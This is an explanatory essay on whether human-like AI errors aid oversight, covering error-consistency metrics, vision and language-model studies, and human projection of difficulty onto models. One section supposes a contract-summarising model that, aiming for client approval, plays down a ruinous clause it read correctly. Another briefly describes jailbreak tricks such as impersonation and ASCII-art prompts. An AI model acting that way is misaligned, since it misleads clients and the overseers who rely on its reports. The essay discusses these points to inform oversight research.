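# Human-like model failures: an aid to oversight or a source of false reassurance

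## What it means for a model to fail like a human

AI models now draft, summarise and check documents, and they sometimes make mistakes. Anyone who relies on their output has to decide how much of it to check. Researchers disagree about whether a model whose mistakes resemble human mistakes is easier to supervise or only seems easier. In this debate, an overseer is a person or system that checks a model's work and can correct or stop it, and a reviewer is an overseer who checks individual outputs.

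Suppose a firm uses a model to summarise contracts, and a reviewer finds two errors. One contract provides that the supplier "shall not be liable for any defect not reported within thirty days". The summary drops the second "not", so the client reads that the supplier is not liable for defects reported on time, which is the reverse of the deal. The other contract is a lease, and its summary lists a guarantor, Harwell Holdings, that appears nowhere in the lease itself.

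Dropping the "not" is a human-like failure, an error that people would also tend to make. Inventing the guarantor is an alien failure, an error that hardly any competent person would make on that case. The definition specifies the case because people can make a similar error in other circumstances. Lawyers who draft from old templates sometimes leave a former client's name in a new contract, but someone summarising a two-party lease with the lease on the desk does not invent a third party.

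### Three senses of likeness

The claim that people would also tend to make a model's error can mean that they fail on the same cases, that they give the same wrong answer, or that their error has the same cause. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

A model that fails on the same cases as people may still give different wrong answers. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave people and models a set of memory tests from psychology, including digit span, in which the subject repeats increasingly long lists of digits. Without intervention, the models recalled lists of up to twenty digits perfectly, while people averaged just under seven. The researchers then made the models forget, either by prompting them to imitate limited human memory or by making them work from a four-slot summary of what they had seen. This brought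 the models' scores closer to human scores, but their mistakes often still differed from people's, even on trials that people also failed. Prompted models typically returned a list of the right length with a digit or two wrong in the middle. Of their wrong lists, 87 per cent had the right length, against 55 per cent of people's. Models working from the summary tended to cut the list short.

A model can resemble a human in which cases it gets wrong or in the wrong answers it gives. A model and a paralegal reviewing a stack of contracts might rarely make errors on the same contract, yet give the same wrong answer whenever they do. Error consistency, discussed in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), measures whether two decision-makers are right and wrong on the same cases, so *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) includes a measure that compares the wrong answers themselves. The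 distinction disappears in yes-or-no tasks, where only one wrong answer is possible.

The causes of a failure are harder to identify. A paralegal might drop the second "not" because of tiredness at the end of the day, while the model might drop it because most clauses of that shape in its training text contain only one. Both would give the same wrong answer about the same clause, but the remedies would differ. *LLMorphism* (2026), a paper about the temptation to see people as language models, argues more generally that similar linguistic output does not entail similar underlying processes.

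Conversely, people and models sometimes make the same kinds of error, perhaps from the same cause, on different cases. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a hidden rule and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, they searched for a short program, a few edits away from the correct one, that would produce exactly that answer. People and reasoning models both oversimplified, settled for rules that fitted only some of the examples, and tied an outcome to the wrong feature of the grid, but they tended to do so on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. The search found such programs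 for about half of the human errors, and a program that reproduces an answer does not show how anybody arrived at it, as LeGris and colleagues acknowledge. A common cause is therefore only a reasonable guess.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, make the boldest claim, that people and models share errors because they share a mechanism. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models both often miss that it gets colder. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that matching errors cannot establish a shared cause, so they also intervened inside the models. They found that the match with human answers depended mostly on neurons that respond to a scenario's particular content, and much less on neurons that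 respond to its abstract structure. They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching. The evidence for people is indirect, since nobody can run the same intervention on them.

Stronger models can look less human in which cases they get wrong but more human in the kind of errors they make, so "human-like" means very little unless the sense is specified. In Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90 and 87 per cent, well above the human 71, but their answers tracked human difficulty less closely than those of weaker models. LeGris and colleagues tried to distinguish human from machine errors by the structure of the reconstructed programs, and found this harder for the models that outperformed people. The two studies used different tasks, so their results do not contradict each other.

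### The case for likeness

People have long built defences against human error. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, list several: casinos rotate their dealers, hospital staff mark the limb before surgery and count the instruments, bookkeepers enter every sum twice, and appeal courts review verdicts. Schneier and Sanders argue that human errors are manageable because they follow a pattern. People make mistakes at the edge of what they know, and they make more of them when tired. One calculus mistake usually comes with others, and someone struggling with calculus is likely to answer "I don't know". The same defences work on a model to the extent that it errs in this way.

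Schneier and Sanders argued that the models of early 2025 did not err in this way. The models' mistakes seemed to turn up anywhere. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it would state either error with full confidence. Schneier and Sanders saw two ways forward. Developers could engineer models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by extending the training on human ratings that helped make ChatGPT successful, with heavier penalties for mistakes that people find unintelligible. Developers could also build new defences suited to models, such as asking the same question many times in different words and combining the answers, a level of repetition that no employee would tolerate.

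They also conceded that some odd behaviour is already human-like. Small changes of wording swing opinion polls as well as models' answers. A model that guesses a familiar place name may be acting somewhat like a person who goes with the first thing that comes to mind. Some models lose track of the middle of a long document. Several of the tricks that get models to break their rules are ordinary social engineering, such as claiming to be someone else or saying that the request is a joke. Other tricks would not fool a person. One group got dangerous answers by spelling out the question in pictures made of typed characters.

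The claim that model errors are scattered rests on examples, and later measurements complicate it. LeGris and colleagues traced between 51 and 63 per cent of each model's wrong answers to a rule close to the correct one, which suggests that those errors were not random. Their finding concerns grid puzzles, however, and does not test whether errors are scattered across subjects. Whether or not they are, the defences used against human error still apply if the model's errors are human-like.

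How well a defence against human error works on a model depends on the defence. Rotating dealers prevents mistakes caused by fatigue. Models do not tire, so rotation would not help even a model that reproduced a tired dealer's mistakes exactly. Giving difficult clauses a second reading works if the model fails on the same cases as people. Counting instruments works whether or not the model fails like a person, because the count reveals a missing clamp whoever left it behind. Schneier and Sanders's argument also relies heavily on people admitting ignorance, which none of the three senses covers. A model could fail on the same clause as a person, with the same wrong answer and for the same reason, without signalling any doubt.

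The psychologist Daniel Kahneman offered a simpler criterion at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Someone had asked him what a modern Turing test would look like, and he suggested a system that makes the mistakes humans make but not ones people find funny or absurd (AIhub, *#NeurIPS2021 invited talks round-up*, 2022). He wondered whether absurd mistakes might fall into a finite list of types that researchers could work through. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) restates this as a rule that mistakes a human might make are acceptable, but absurd ones are not.

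A remark about the Turing test need not be read that strongly. Kahneman's other comments on the subject are about how errors strike people. In an interview, *Clearly AI is going to win* (Adams, 2021), he said that a mistake by an AI looks "completely foolish to humans, or almost evil", and that self-driving cars would have to be far safer than human drivers before people accepted them. This seems right as a prediction about public tolerance, but it is less useful as a guide to checking contracts because it sorts errors by how they look rather than by the harm they do. Anyone who knows the parties will strike out the absurd invented guarantor in seconds, whereas the missing "not" is a forgivable mistake that could lose the client the claim.

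### The case against

Some critics worry that human-like errors seem minor because they are familiar. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues ran experiments in which 901 people judged whether a face was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted a second meeting. Each person answered, saw advice from a decision aid, and answered again. The aids were equally accurate, but some failed on the cases most people get wrong and others on the cases most people get right. Participants rated the human-like aids as more accurate, more useful and more predictable. When the advice contradicted their own answer, they switched 43 per cent of the time with the human-like aids and 26 per cent with the opposite kind. They were worse at rejecting bad advice from the human-like aids, but they also accepted more of the good advice. Their final answers were slightly more accurate with the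 aids that erred unlike people, though the difference was at the edge of statistical significance. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that human-like mistakes may seem less severe, but they did not test that explanation.

A second worry is that a model and its reviewer may make the same error. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* describes work by Blake McShane, David Gal and Adam Duhachek on researchers' habit of using arbitrary thresholds to interpret results in black and white. Models make the same mistake, and a scientist with that habit will find the model's interpretation sound. Using another model as the reviewer does not remove the problem. In one set of benchmark results in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Reviewers may also monitor a system less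 once it is usually right, which psychologists call automation complacency.

The deepest objection is that a model may have the wrong objective, and its errors may not reveal this. A model's objective is what its behaviour is directed at, which may differ from what its training rewarded. A model that makes an error falls short of its objective, but a model with the wrong objective can fail the client while working competently. Suppose the contract model's behaviour is directed at summaries that clients approve of, when the firm wanted accurate ones. For most contracts, both objectives produce the same summary. Then a client who is eager to sign sends in a contract with a ruinous termination clause, and the model plays the clause down in its summary despite having read it correctly. The tested situations are the range of inputs and circumstances in which people have observed and checked the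 model. If they include no contracts with unwelcome terms, people cannot predict this failure from the model's past errors, however human those errors were.

Success in training cannot rule this out, because training rewards a model only for what it does on the training cases. If accuracy and approval lead to the same summary on every training contract, they earn the same reward, and which objective the model ends up with depends on other things, such as which is easier to learn. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a model stays competent in new situations but pursues an objective its developers did not intend. LeGris and colleagues found that some wrong answers to the grid puzzles followed from rules that reproduced every worked example and differed from the intended rule only on the test grid. Such rules accounted for 1.7 per cent of the human errors they could reconstruct and,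 on a smaller set of puzzles, 6.7 per cent of those by the model Qwen3.5-27B. A rule for colouring grids is not an objective, but in both cases the examples fit more than one candidate. More varied training eliminates more candidates, but it cannot include every contract the model will meet.

### Four questions

People who disagree about human-like failure are often answering different questions.

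- Can overseers predict where the model will fail? A lawyer could guess that a clause with two negatives is risky. Nobody would guess that a plain two-party lease would produce a guarantor.
- Can they catch the failure once it has happened? Here the order flips. The guarantor is easy to spot, and the reversed clause reads like a normal sentence about liability.
- Will they stay attentive? That depends on what months of mostly correct summaries do to the person reading them, and on whether an occasional familiar slip keeps that person alert or reassures them.
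- Can they infer the model's objective from how it behaves? The two errors in the contract summaries are no help with this. Both are compatible with a model directed at accuracy, and both are compatible with one directed at approval.

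## Measuring how far a model's errors match human errors

Overseers need to know how closely a model's errors match human errors before they can rely on the resemblance or guard against it. To measure this, researchers give the same cases to the model and to several people, and mark every answer right or wrong. They then calculate how far the model's errors coincide with each person's, and do the same for pairs of people. People do not all fail on the same cases, so the agreement between two people is the level to expect from a model that errs like a person.

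### Error consistency

Suppose a paralegal and a model each read the same 100 contract clauses and state who bears the loss under each one. The paralegal gets 80 right and the model gets 90.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegal right | 75 | 5 |
| Paralegal wrong | 15 | 5 |

They were both right or both wrong on 80 of the 100 clauses, an observed agreement of 0.80. Much of that is unremarkable, because two accurate readers will mostly be right together even if their errors are unrelated. The agreement to expect from unrelated errors depends only on the human's accuracy, p_h, and the model's, p_m:

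expected agreement = p_h p_m + (1 − p_h)(1 − p_m)

In the example this comes to 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74. Error consistency, written kappa, is the agreement beyond that level as a fraction of the room left above it:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

That gives a kappa of 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23. Kappa is 0 when the errors coincide only as often as chance would produce, 1 when the two readers fail on exactly the same cases, and negative when each tends to succeed where the other fails. Here both readers got the same 5 clauses wrong, where chance predicts 2, and this paralegal would probably miss those 5 when reviewing the model's work.

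A kappa of 0.23 between a model and a paralegal is hard to interpret without the kappa between two paralegals on the same clauses. If the two paralegals reach 0.25, the model's errors match a paralegal's almost as closely as another paralegal's do, but if they reach 0.60, the model's errors match much less closely.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to interpret kappa. Suppose the model copied the paralegal's result, right or wrong, on some share of the clauses and answered independently on the rest. Kappa would equal the share copied if the two were equally accurate overall, but it also reflects any difference in their accuracy. In the example, copying on about 19 per cent of the clauses would produce the kappa of 0.23.

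A difference in accuracy also caps kappa, because a model that makes 10 errors cannot share all 20 of the paralegal's. Even if the paralegal had missed every clause that the model missed, kappa would have been only 0.62. The cap falls further as the model becomes more accurate than the person. If the model got 99 clauses right and the paralegal, still at 80, also missed the one it got wrong, kappa would be only 0.08, even though the paralegal made every error the model made. So a low kappa for a very accurate model is not evidence that its errors are unlike human ones. A reviewer may learn more from the share of the model's errors that a person also makes. In the original example, the paralegal made 5 of the model's 10 errors, compared with the 2 that the paralegal's overall error rate would predict.

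### Comparing the wrong answers

Kappa counts any two wrong answers to the same case as a match, even if the answers differ. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Binxia Xu and colleagues give the example of two equally accurate image classifiers, one that mistakes bears for cats and another that mistakes them for books. They propose two measures that can tell such systems apart.

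Misclassification agreement is the rate at which two parties give the same wrong answer on the cases both got wrong, corrected for chance in the same way as kappa. The agreement expected by chance is what would arise if each party chose its wrong answers independently, at its own usual rates. Suppose that on the five shared errors the paralegal answered "client" three times, "insurer" once and "supplier" once, and that the model gave the same answers except on the last clause, where the paralegal answered "supplier" and the model answered "insurer". They agree on 4 of the 5. The agreement expected by chance is 0.6 × 0.6 for "client" plus 0.2 × 0.4 for "insurer", or 0.44, so misclassification agreement is (0.80 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), about 0.64. A figure based on five cases is too unreliable to trust, and such small samples are the measure's main practical weakness, because accurate systems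 share few errors.

Class-level error similarity compares the wrong answers that two parties give for each correct answer, such as how often each labels a bear as a cat, dog or book. The two parties need not fail on the same cases, or even see the same cases. For each class, the researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, to compare the two distributions of wrong answers. They add up these divergences, giving more weight to classes that produce more errors, to get a total D. The similarity is 1 / (1 + D), so identical distributions score 1. The calculation needs only a table of how often each party confuses one class with another, so it can compare a new model with people whose individual answers no longer exist.

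Error consistency measures how far a model and humans fail on the same cases. Misclassification agreement measures how far they give the same wrong answer when both fail. Class-level error similarity measures whether they confuse the same classes about as often, so a model that takes bears for dogs as often as people do will score well even if it mistakes different bears. None of the three metrics measures whether the errors have the same cause.

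The measures can also give conflicting results. Across a large set of distorted images, *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* found pairs with high error consistency but low misclassification agreement mostly where the distortion was so heavy that both parties did badly. They failed on the same images but gave different wrong answers. Low error consistency with high misclassification agreement appeared mostly where both were accurate.

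### Results for image recognition

Most measurements come from image recognition, where large sets of human answers are available. In *Beyond accuracy*, Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann introduced error consistency, measured by kappa, as a way to compare people with image classifiers. They used experiments in which people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose among 16 categories. On images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.33. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, reached 0.07 with people, as did CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system that led a benchmark of brain-likeness at the time. The networks' errors matched one another's much more closely, and one pair with quite different designs reached 0.79.

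*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes some of the low kappa between people and networks to accuracy, because people are about as accurate as one another, while those networks were often much less accurate than people. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 kinds of altered image, typically with four to six people for each kind. When Klein and colleagues recalculated the results with confidence intervals, people were still clearly more consistent with one another than with the models. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because each model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'.

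That benchmark mixes images that people recognise easily with images that they can hardly make out. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted the images by how hard people found them. They first converted human accuracies to a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. Then, for each level of each distortion, they took the drop in accuracy from undistorted images and divided it by the spread of human scores on the undistorted ones. This puts blur, noise and low contrast on a single scale of human difficulty. The conditions fell into four groups: almost no loss of accuracy, mild difficulty, severe difficulty, and an extreme group in which people were guessing. They left the extreme group out of the comparison because guesses cannot show whether a model's errors resemble human ones.

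Xu and colleagues tested 31 models from three families: convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patches; vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of the image to one another from the start; and vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. For each model, they averaged its error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people.

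| Difficulty for people | Closer to human errors | Further from human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Vision-language models, convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Severe | Vision-language models, vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

Under severe blur and noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Under mild distortion, the vision transformers were the least human-like family, though often the most accurate. Overall, no model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other, but several came close on misclassification agreement under mild distortion, apparently because some images look like a particular wrong object to both people and models.

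Xu and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the convolutional networks' decline. These networks rely heavily on texture, and in a mildly distorted image texture and shape usually still indicate the same object. People and networks could then make similar errors while using different cues, until heavier distortion made those cues lead to different answers. Whatever the reason, the similarity measured on easy images did not hold on hard ones. A firm that was reassured by its model's human-like errors on clean contracts could not assume that the errors would also be human-like on faded scans.

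The 31 models did not include the large commercial systems, some of which have since reached the human level of error consistency on one task. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes and compared their answers with those of ten people. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people. Four of those, all closed commercial models, were at least as consistent with people in their errors as people were with one another, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The median for the other 30 was 78 per cent of the level between people. Accuracy predicted error consistency only weakly (rank correlation 0.38).

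Eighty images is a small test, and Athreya and Malladi found that human likeness on one task was a poor predictor of likeness on another. They ran three further tasks, including picking the odd one out among three colours, and scored the results against human data. The rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. A model that groups colours as people do may therefore be no more human-like than most when it groups objects.

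### Training toward human judgements

Developers have tried to make vision models more human-like by training them on human judgements. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used a task in which people see three pictures and pick the one that does not belong. They trained a teacher model to imitate these choices, used it to label many new triplets, and trained several existing vision models on the labels. When the choice depended on broad categories, such as telling animals from tools, the original models matched the majority choice 36 to 57 per cent of the time. The retrained models matched it 66 to 69 per cent of the time, above the 62 per cent agreement among people. They also tended to be uncertain about the triplets that people took longest to judge.

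*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) later reported a similar result. Nine models trained by this method predicted people's choices 58 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for their originals.

These results concern similarity judgements, which have no right answer. A model could group objects exactly as people do and still misidentify different photographs than people do. The most direct evidence about errors comes from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that models tend to misidentify and people identify more reliably. The retrained models did better on it by up to 9.5 percentage points. This suggests that the training removed some errors that people would be unlikely to make, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors were closer to human ones.

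A much cruder method has raised error consistency itself. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images given to an already trained vision-language model. Its kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, which by their account halved the gap to human agreement. Models that other researchers had trained on blurred images stayed well below 0.2. The blur probably helps because the people in these experiments saw each image too briefly for their visual system to pass on much fine detail.

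Wolff and colleagues point out that a classifier can achieve the highest possible error consistency with people only if it roughly matches their accuracy. For a model that is already more accurate than people, becoming more human-like by this measure can mean making more mistakes. This counts against Schneier and Sanders's proposal to engineer models towards human-like errors, at least if developers optimized for kappa.

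### Language models

Contracts are text, and there is less evidence on language models. Researchers have often measured related quantities instead, such as the correlations between human and model success rates that LeGris and colleagues reported for grid puzzles. Klein and colleagues mention a 2025 variant of error consistency designed for comparing language models.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared the wrong answers of ten Qwen and Llama models with those of students. It used 3,202 multiple-choice exam questions, each with four options and answers from at least 50 students. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49 and 59 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. The largest Qwen model made about a quarter as many errors as the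 smallest, 435 against 1,781, and its errors were slightly more typical of students.

It is hard to judge how human-like the models' 59 per cent is, because Liu and colleagues do not report how often students who get a question wrong pick the most common wrong answer. If that rate is much higher, the models fall well short of human agreement. The models also date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger.

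The same model can also look more or less human depending on the format of the question. The figures above come from showing a model all four options and having it choose a letter, as a student would. When Liu and colleagues instead scored the text of each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, the match with students fell to between 39 and 44 per cent, and the largest Qwen model made three times as many errors.

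### Limits of the measures

All of these measures depend on errors, and a good model makes few. If a paralegal gets 95 per cent of clauses right and a model gets 99 per cent, they would be expected to share one error by chance in every 2,000 clauses. Kappa is zero if only one of them makes errors on the test, however many it makes, and undefined if neither does. Results from small tests are also unstable. If the model in the worked example had avoided just two of the five shared errors, kappa would have dropped from 0.23 to 0.11.

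Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for kappa can span 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 benchmark. They recommend at least 1,000 cases for each participant, hard enough to keep accuracy at or below 90 per cent and ideally around 75 per cent.

Following that advice means choosing hard cases. A firm whose paralegals are nearly always right would have to assemble a test full of double negatives, cross-references and badly drafted exceptions. The test could produce a respectable kappa, but that would be little evidence of how the model fails on routine leases, where its rare errors might be of a completely different kind, such as an invented guarantor. The firm could instead test on ordinary contracts, but it would have to wait a long time for enough errors to accumulate. I expect most firms to need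 both kinds of test, with separate figures for each.

Even a precise estimate of kappa does not show why errors coincide. *Beyond accuracy* illustrates this with sorting algorithms, which can work in entirely different ways and still produce identical output.

In 2023, Imagen, an image generator that researchers adapted to classify pictures, had the most human-like errors yet measured on the benchmark, with a kappa of 0.31. Wolff and colleagues traced most of this similarity to a routine step that shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before Imagen processes it, rather than to learning to generate images, which researchers had suggested might be the reason. When they shrank the pictures in the same way for their own model, which does not generate images, its kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.35.

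Data from inside the models helps only partly. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* found that models with similar errors also tended to have similar internal representations, but had no such data for people. Fitting models to human behaviour can make causes harder to identify. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found that vision models with distinct internal representations became much more alike after researchers fitted them to people's odd-one-out choices. A close match to people after such fitting reveals little about how the original model worked, and even less about its objective.

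## Predicting where a model will fail

Error measurements describe mistakes a model has already made, but an overseer who cannot read everything has to predict where the next ones will occur and check there. People tend to expect a model to make mistakes where people do, even if it errs elsewhere. When a model's mistakes do match people's, predicting them seems easy, because anyone who knows which clauses trouble a paralegal also knows which summaries to check.

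### Human projection

Human projection means assuming that what people find hard or similar is also hard or similar for a model. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) describes it as judging a machine the way we ordinarily judge people. In the paper's experiment with a parenting chatbot, people projected similarity, but projections of difficulty matter more to someone deciding what to check.

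On this account, people who judge a colleague assume that the chance of success on a task rises with the colleague's ability and falls with the task's difficulty. A failure on an easy task is therefore strong evidence of low ability, and a success on a hard task is strong evidence of high ability. Suppose a good paralegal misreads a plain notice clause 1 per cent of the time and a poor one 10 per cent. A single misreading multiplies the odds that the paralegal is poor by ten. On a clause with three nested exceptions, where the good paralegal fails 40 per cent of the time and the poor one 60 per cent, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

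Projection enters when somebody reasons like this about a model without knowing what the model finds difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that the person attributes to a task as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the model = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the model

The weight λ runs from 0, for someone who knows exactly what the model finds hard, to 1, for someone who treats the model as another human. A reviewer with λ near 1 who sees the contract model misread a plain notice clause will expect it to do badly everywhere. If the same reviewer sees it interpret the nested exceptions correctly, they will see no need to check the notice clauses. Both inferences would be reasonable about a paralegal, but either could be wrong about the model.

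Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science. They measured human difficulty as the share of adults recruited online who got each problem wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent for people, but its success was unrelated to human difficulty. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, from those that nearly everybody solved to those that most people missed.

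They then asked 911 people to forecast ChatGPT's chance of success on ten problems each, and another 222 to forecast the chance of a randomly chosen person. Participants had to attempt each problem before forecasting, but did not know how hard it was rated. The forecasts for ChatGPT averaged 80 per cent, almost exactly its actual success rate. However, they fell from about 90 per cent on the easiest problems to about 65 per cent on the hardest, which was too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones.

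For every ten-point increase in human difficulty, forecasts fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and almost 7 for a person. Part of this difference seems to come from a belief that machines are better at mathematics, because the most optimistic tenth of those forecasting for a person lowered their forecasts at nearly the same rate as those forecasting for ChatGPT. The smaller drop for ChatGPT therefore need not mean that people projected human difficulty onto it only half as strongly.

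Participants also revised their forecasts as the theory predicts. After seeing ChatGPT succeed on one problem, they raised their forecast for another problem more if the first had been hard for people. After seeing it fail, they lowered their forecast more if the first had been easy for people, though this effect was smaller.

The participants had no record of ChatGPT's results, so human difficulty was a reasonable first guess about how it would perform. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute projection partly to limited information. A reviewer in a firm has more information to use because results accumulate.

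### When experience does not correct the forecast

Dreyfuss and Raux ran a second experiment in which participants did see results accumulate. The researchers sorted the problems into an easier and a harder pool and made the AI's success rate the same in both.

| | People's success rate | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems | 78% | 66% |
| Harder problems | 23% | 66% |

Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or the AI, and saw after each one whether the chosen solver had succeeded. They then decided who should solve ten more problems from each pool. The best plan was to give the easier problems to people and the harder ones to the AI.

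One group's AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group's AI was called a "black box", and the instructions described it without any human reference. In the Morgan group, 34 per cent over-adopted, giving the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15 per cent in the black-box group. Only 55 per cent of the Morgan group chose the best plan, compared with 73 per cent of the black-box group.

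The theory explains why 60 results might not be enough. Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI, and sees it beat people on hard problems, concludes that it is more able than people and should also beat them on easy problems. This person therefore gives it every problem. Refusing the AI can be just as stable, because someone who never uses it never sees it succeed. A person who fully projects cannot settle on the mixed plan, however good it is.

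The groups had only 59 and 58 people. In an earlier sample of 309, people given the black-box description also over-adopted less, but they did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the lack of improvement to participants misjudging which pool was harder for people, so in the second sample they labelled the pools as grade-school and high-school problems. The evidence for better choices therefore comes only from the smaller sample. The black-box description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in over-adoption remained after adjusting for this.

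Although people over-adopted Morgan, they did better than they would have if an unfamiliar-looking system had put them off using AI entirely. Over 20 problems, the best plan would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI handled every problem and 10.1 if people did.

Morgan and the black box had the same success rates and differed only in presentation. So the experiment shows that a human appearance encourages projection, but not that human-like errors mislead anyone. Researchers can measure whether a model's failures follow human difficulty, and if they did, projection would give good forecasts.

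### Whether models find hard what people find hard

ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, and even in its own generation the evidence was mixed. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They rated the difficulty of each item by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it. The models' accuracy fell as this difficulty rose, and the correlations were high almost everywhere. The result probably differs from Dreyfuss and Raux's because sums of up to 100 digits and anagrams of up to 20 letters cover a much wider range of difficulty than school mathematics.

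Even with that correlation, users had no level of difficulty at which they could rely on the models. The models kept failing on some of the easiest items, and newer versions improved mostly on the hard ones. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who has watched a model add 50-digit numbers and is then baffled when it gets "Add 3913 and 92" wrong. The one exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. An overseer who checked only the hard cases would have caught a disproportionate share of the errors but missed the unexpected ones on easy items.

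Failures also became harder to notice in later models. Early models often failed to produce a usable answer, while later ones gave a plausible wrong answer instead, and they did not decline to answer more often as the questions got harder. People who marked the answers frequently accepted wrong ones. Their marking was dependable only on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams, where an answer is simple to check. The study excluded models that reason at length or use external tools, so its error rates are now out of date.

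Later work finds a weaker link with human difficulty, at least on individual questions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared more than 20 models, including GPT-5, with students who had taken the same questions in field tests. The questions came from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the two halves of the SAT, the American college admission test. To measure what the models found hard, they treated the models as a class of examinees and fitted the Rasch model, a standard formula in exam design:

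chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This has the same form as the mental model that Dreyfuss and Raux attribute to people, but here the difficulties came from the models' own errors. They matched the students' difficulties poorly, even less well than the models' direct estimates of how hard students would find each question. Those estimates had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the actual difficulties, with averages of 0.41 for SAT mathematics and 0.13 for the medical exam. Many questions that students found hard were trivial for the models. That alone weakens the correlation for the error-based difficulties, because when the models make few errors, a handful of them determines the order of difficulty.

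The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results. LeGris and colleagues' grid puzzles showed the same pattern in success rates. Li and colleagues also found that the models predicted their own errors little better than chance. A firm could not have relied on these models to flag the summaries that needed checking.

The match looks better for whole tasks. *HUME* (2025), a comparison of people and models on tasks such as classifying or matching texts, reports an average rank correlation of 0.52 over 19 combinations of task and language, and 0.47 for GPT-5. That could help a firm decide whether to check leases more closely than supply contracts, but it is less useful for deciding which leases to check. The margin of error is also wide, because there are only 19 data points.

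*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), which concerns trying out exams on models instead of students, notes that models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but that the extent varies widely between subjects and tests. It also cites a Brazilian school test of 1,031 questions on which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty. An overseer who knows that a model's order of difficulty is roughly the same as the human one may therefore still misjudge how often the model fails.

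What people find difficult does not always predict where a model will fail. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of models that grade short written answers, found no reliable relation between how well human markers agreed with each other on a question and how well a model agreed with them. Human markers disagree when the marking scheme is vague or an answer is ambiguous. The models had trouble with other things, such as children's spelling and the way software splits text into pieces before a model reads it. By analogy, a model may misread a simple clause because it was badly scanned, and will not necessarily misread a clause that two lawyers would argue over.

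Small changes in wording can also cause failures that a task's difficulty for people would not predict. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that penalises failures on slightly reworded versions of an instruction, which most people would find equally easy. For instructions about the number of words in a reply, GPT-5 fell from 96 to 88 per cent, and the smaller Qwen3-32B from 83 to 40.

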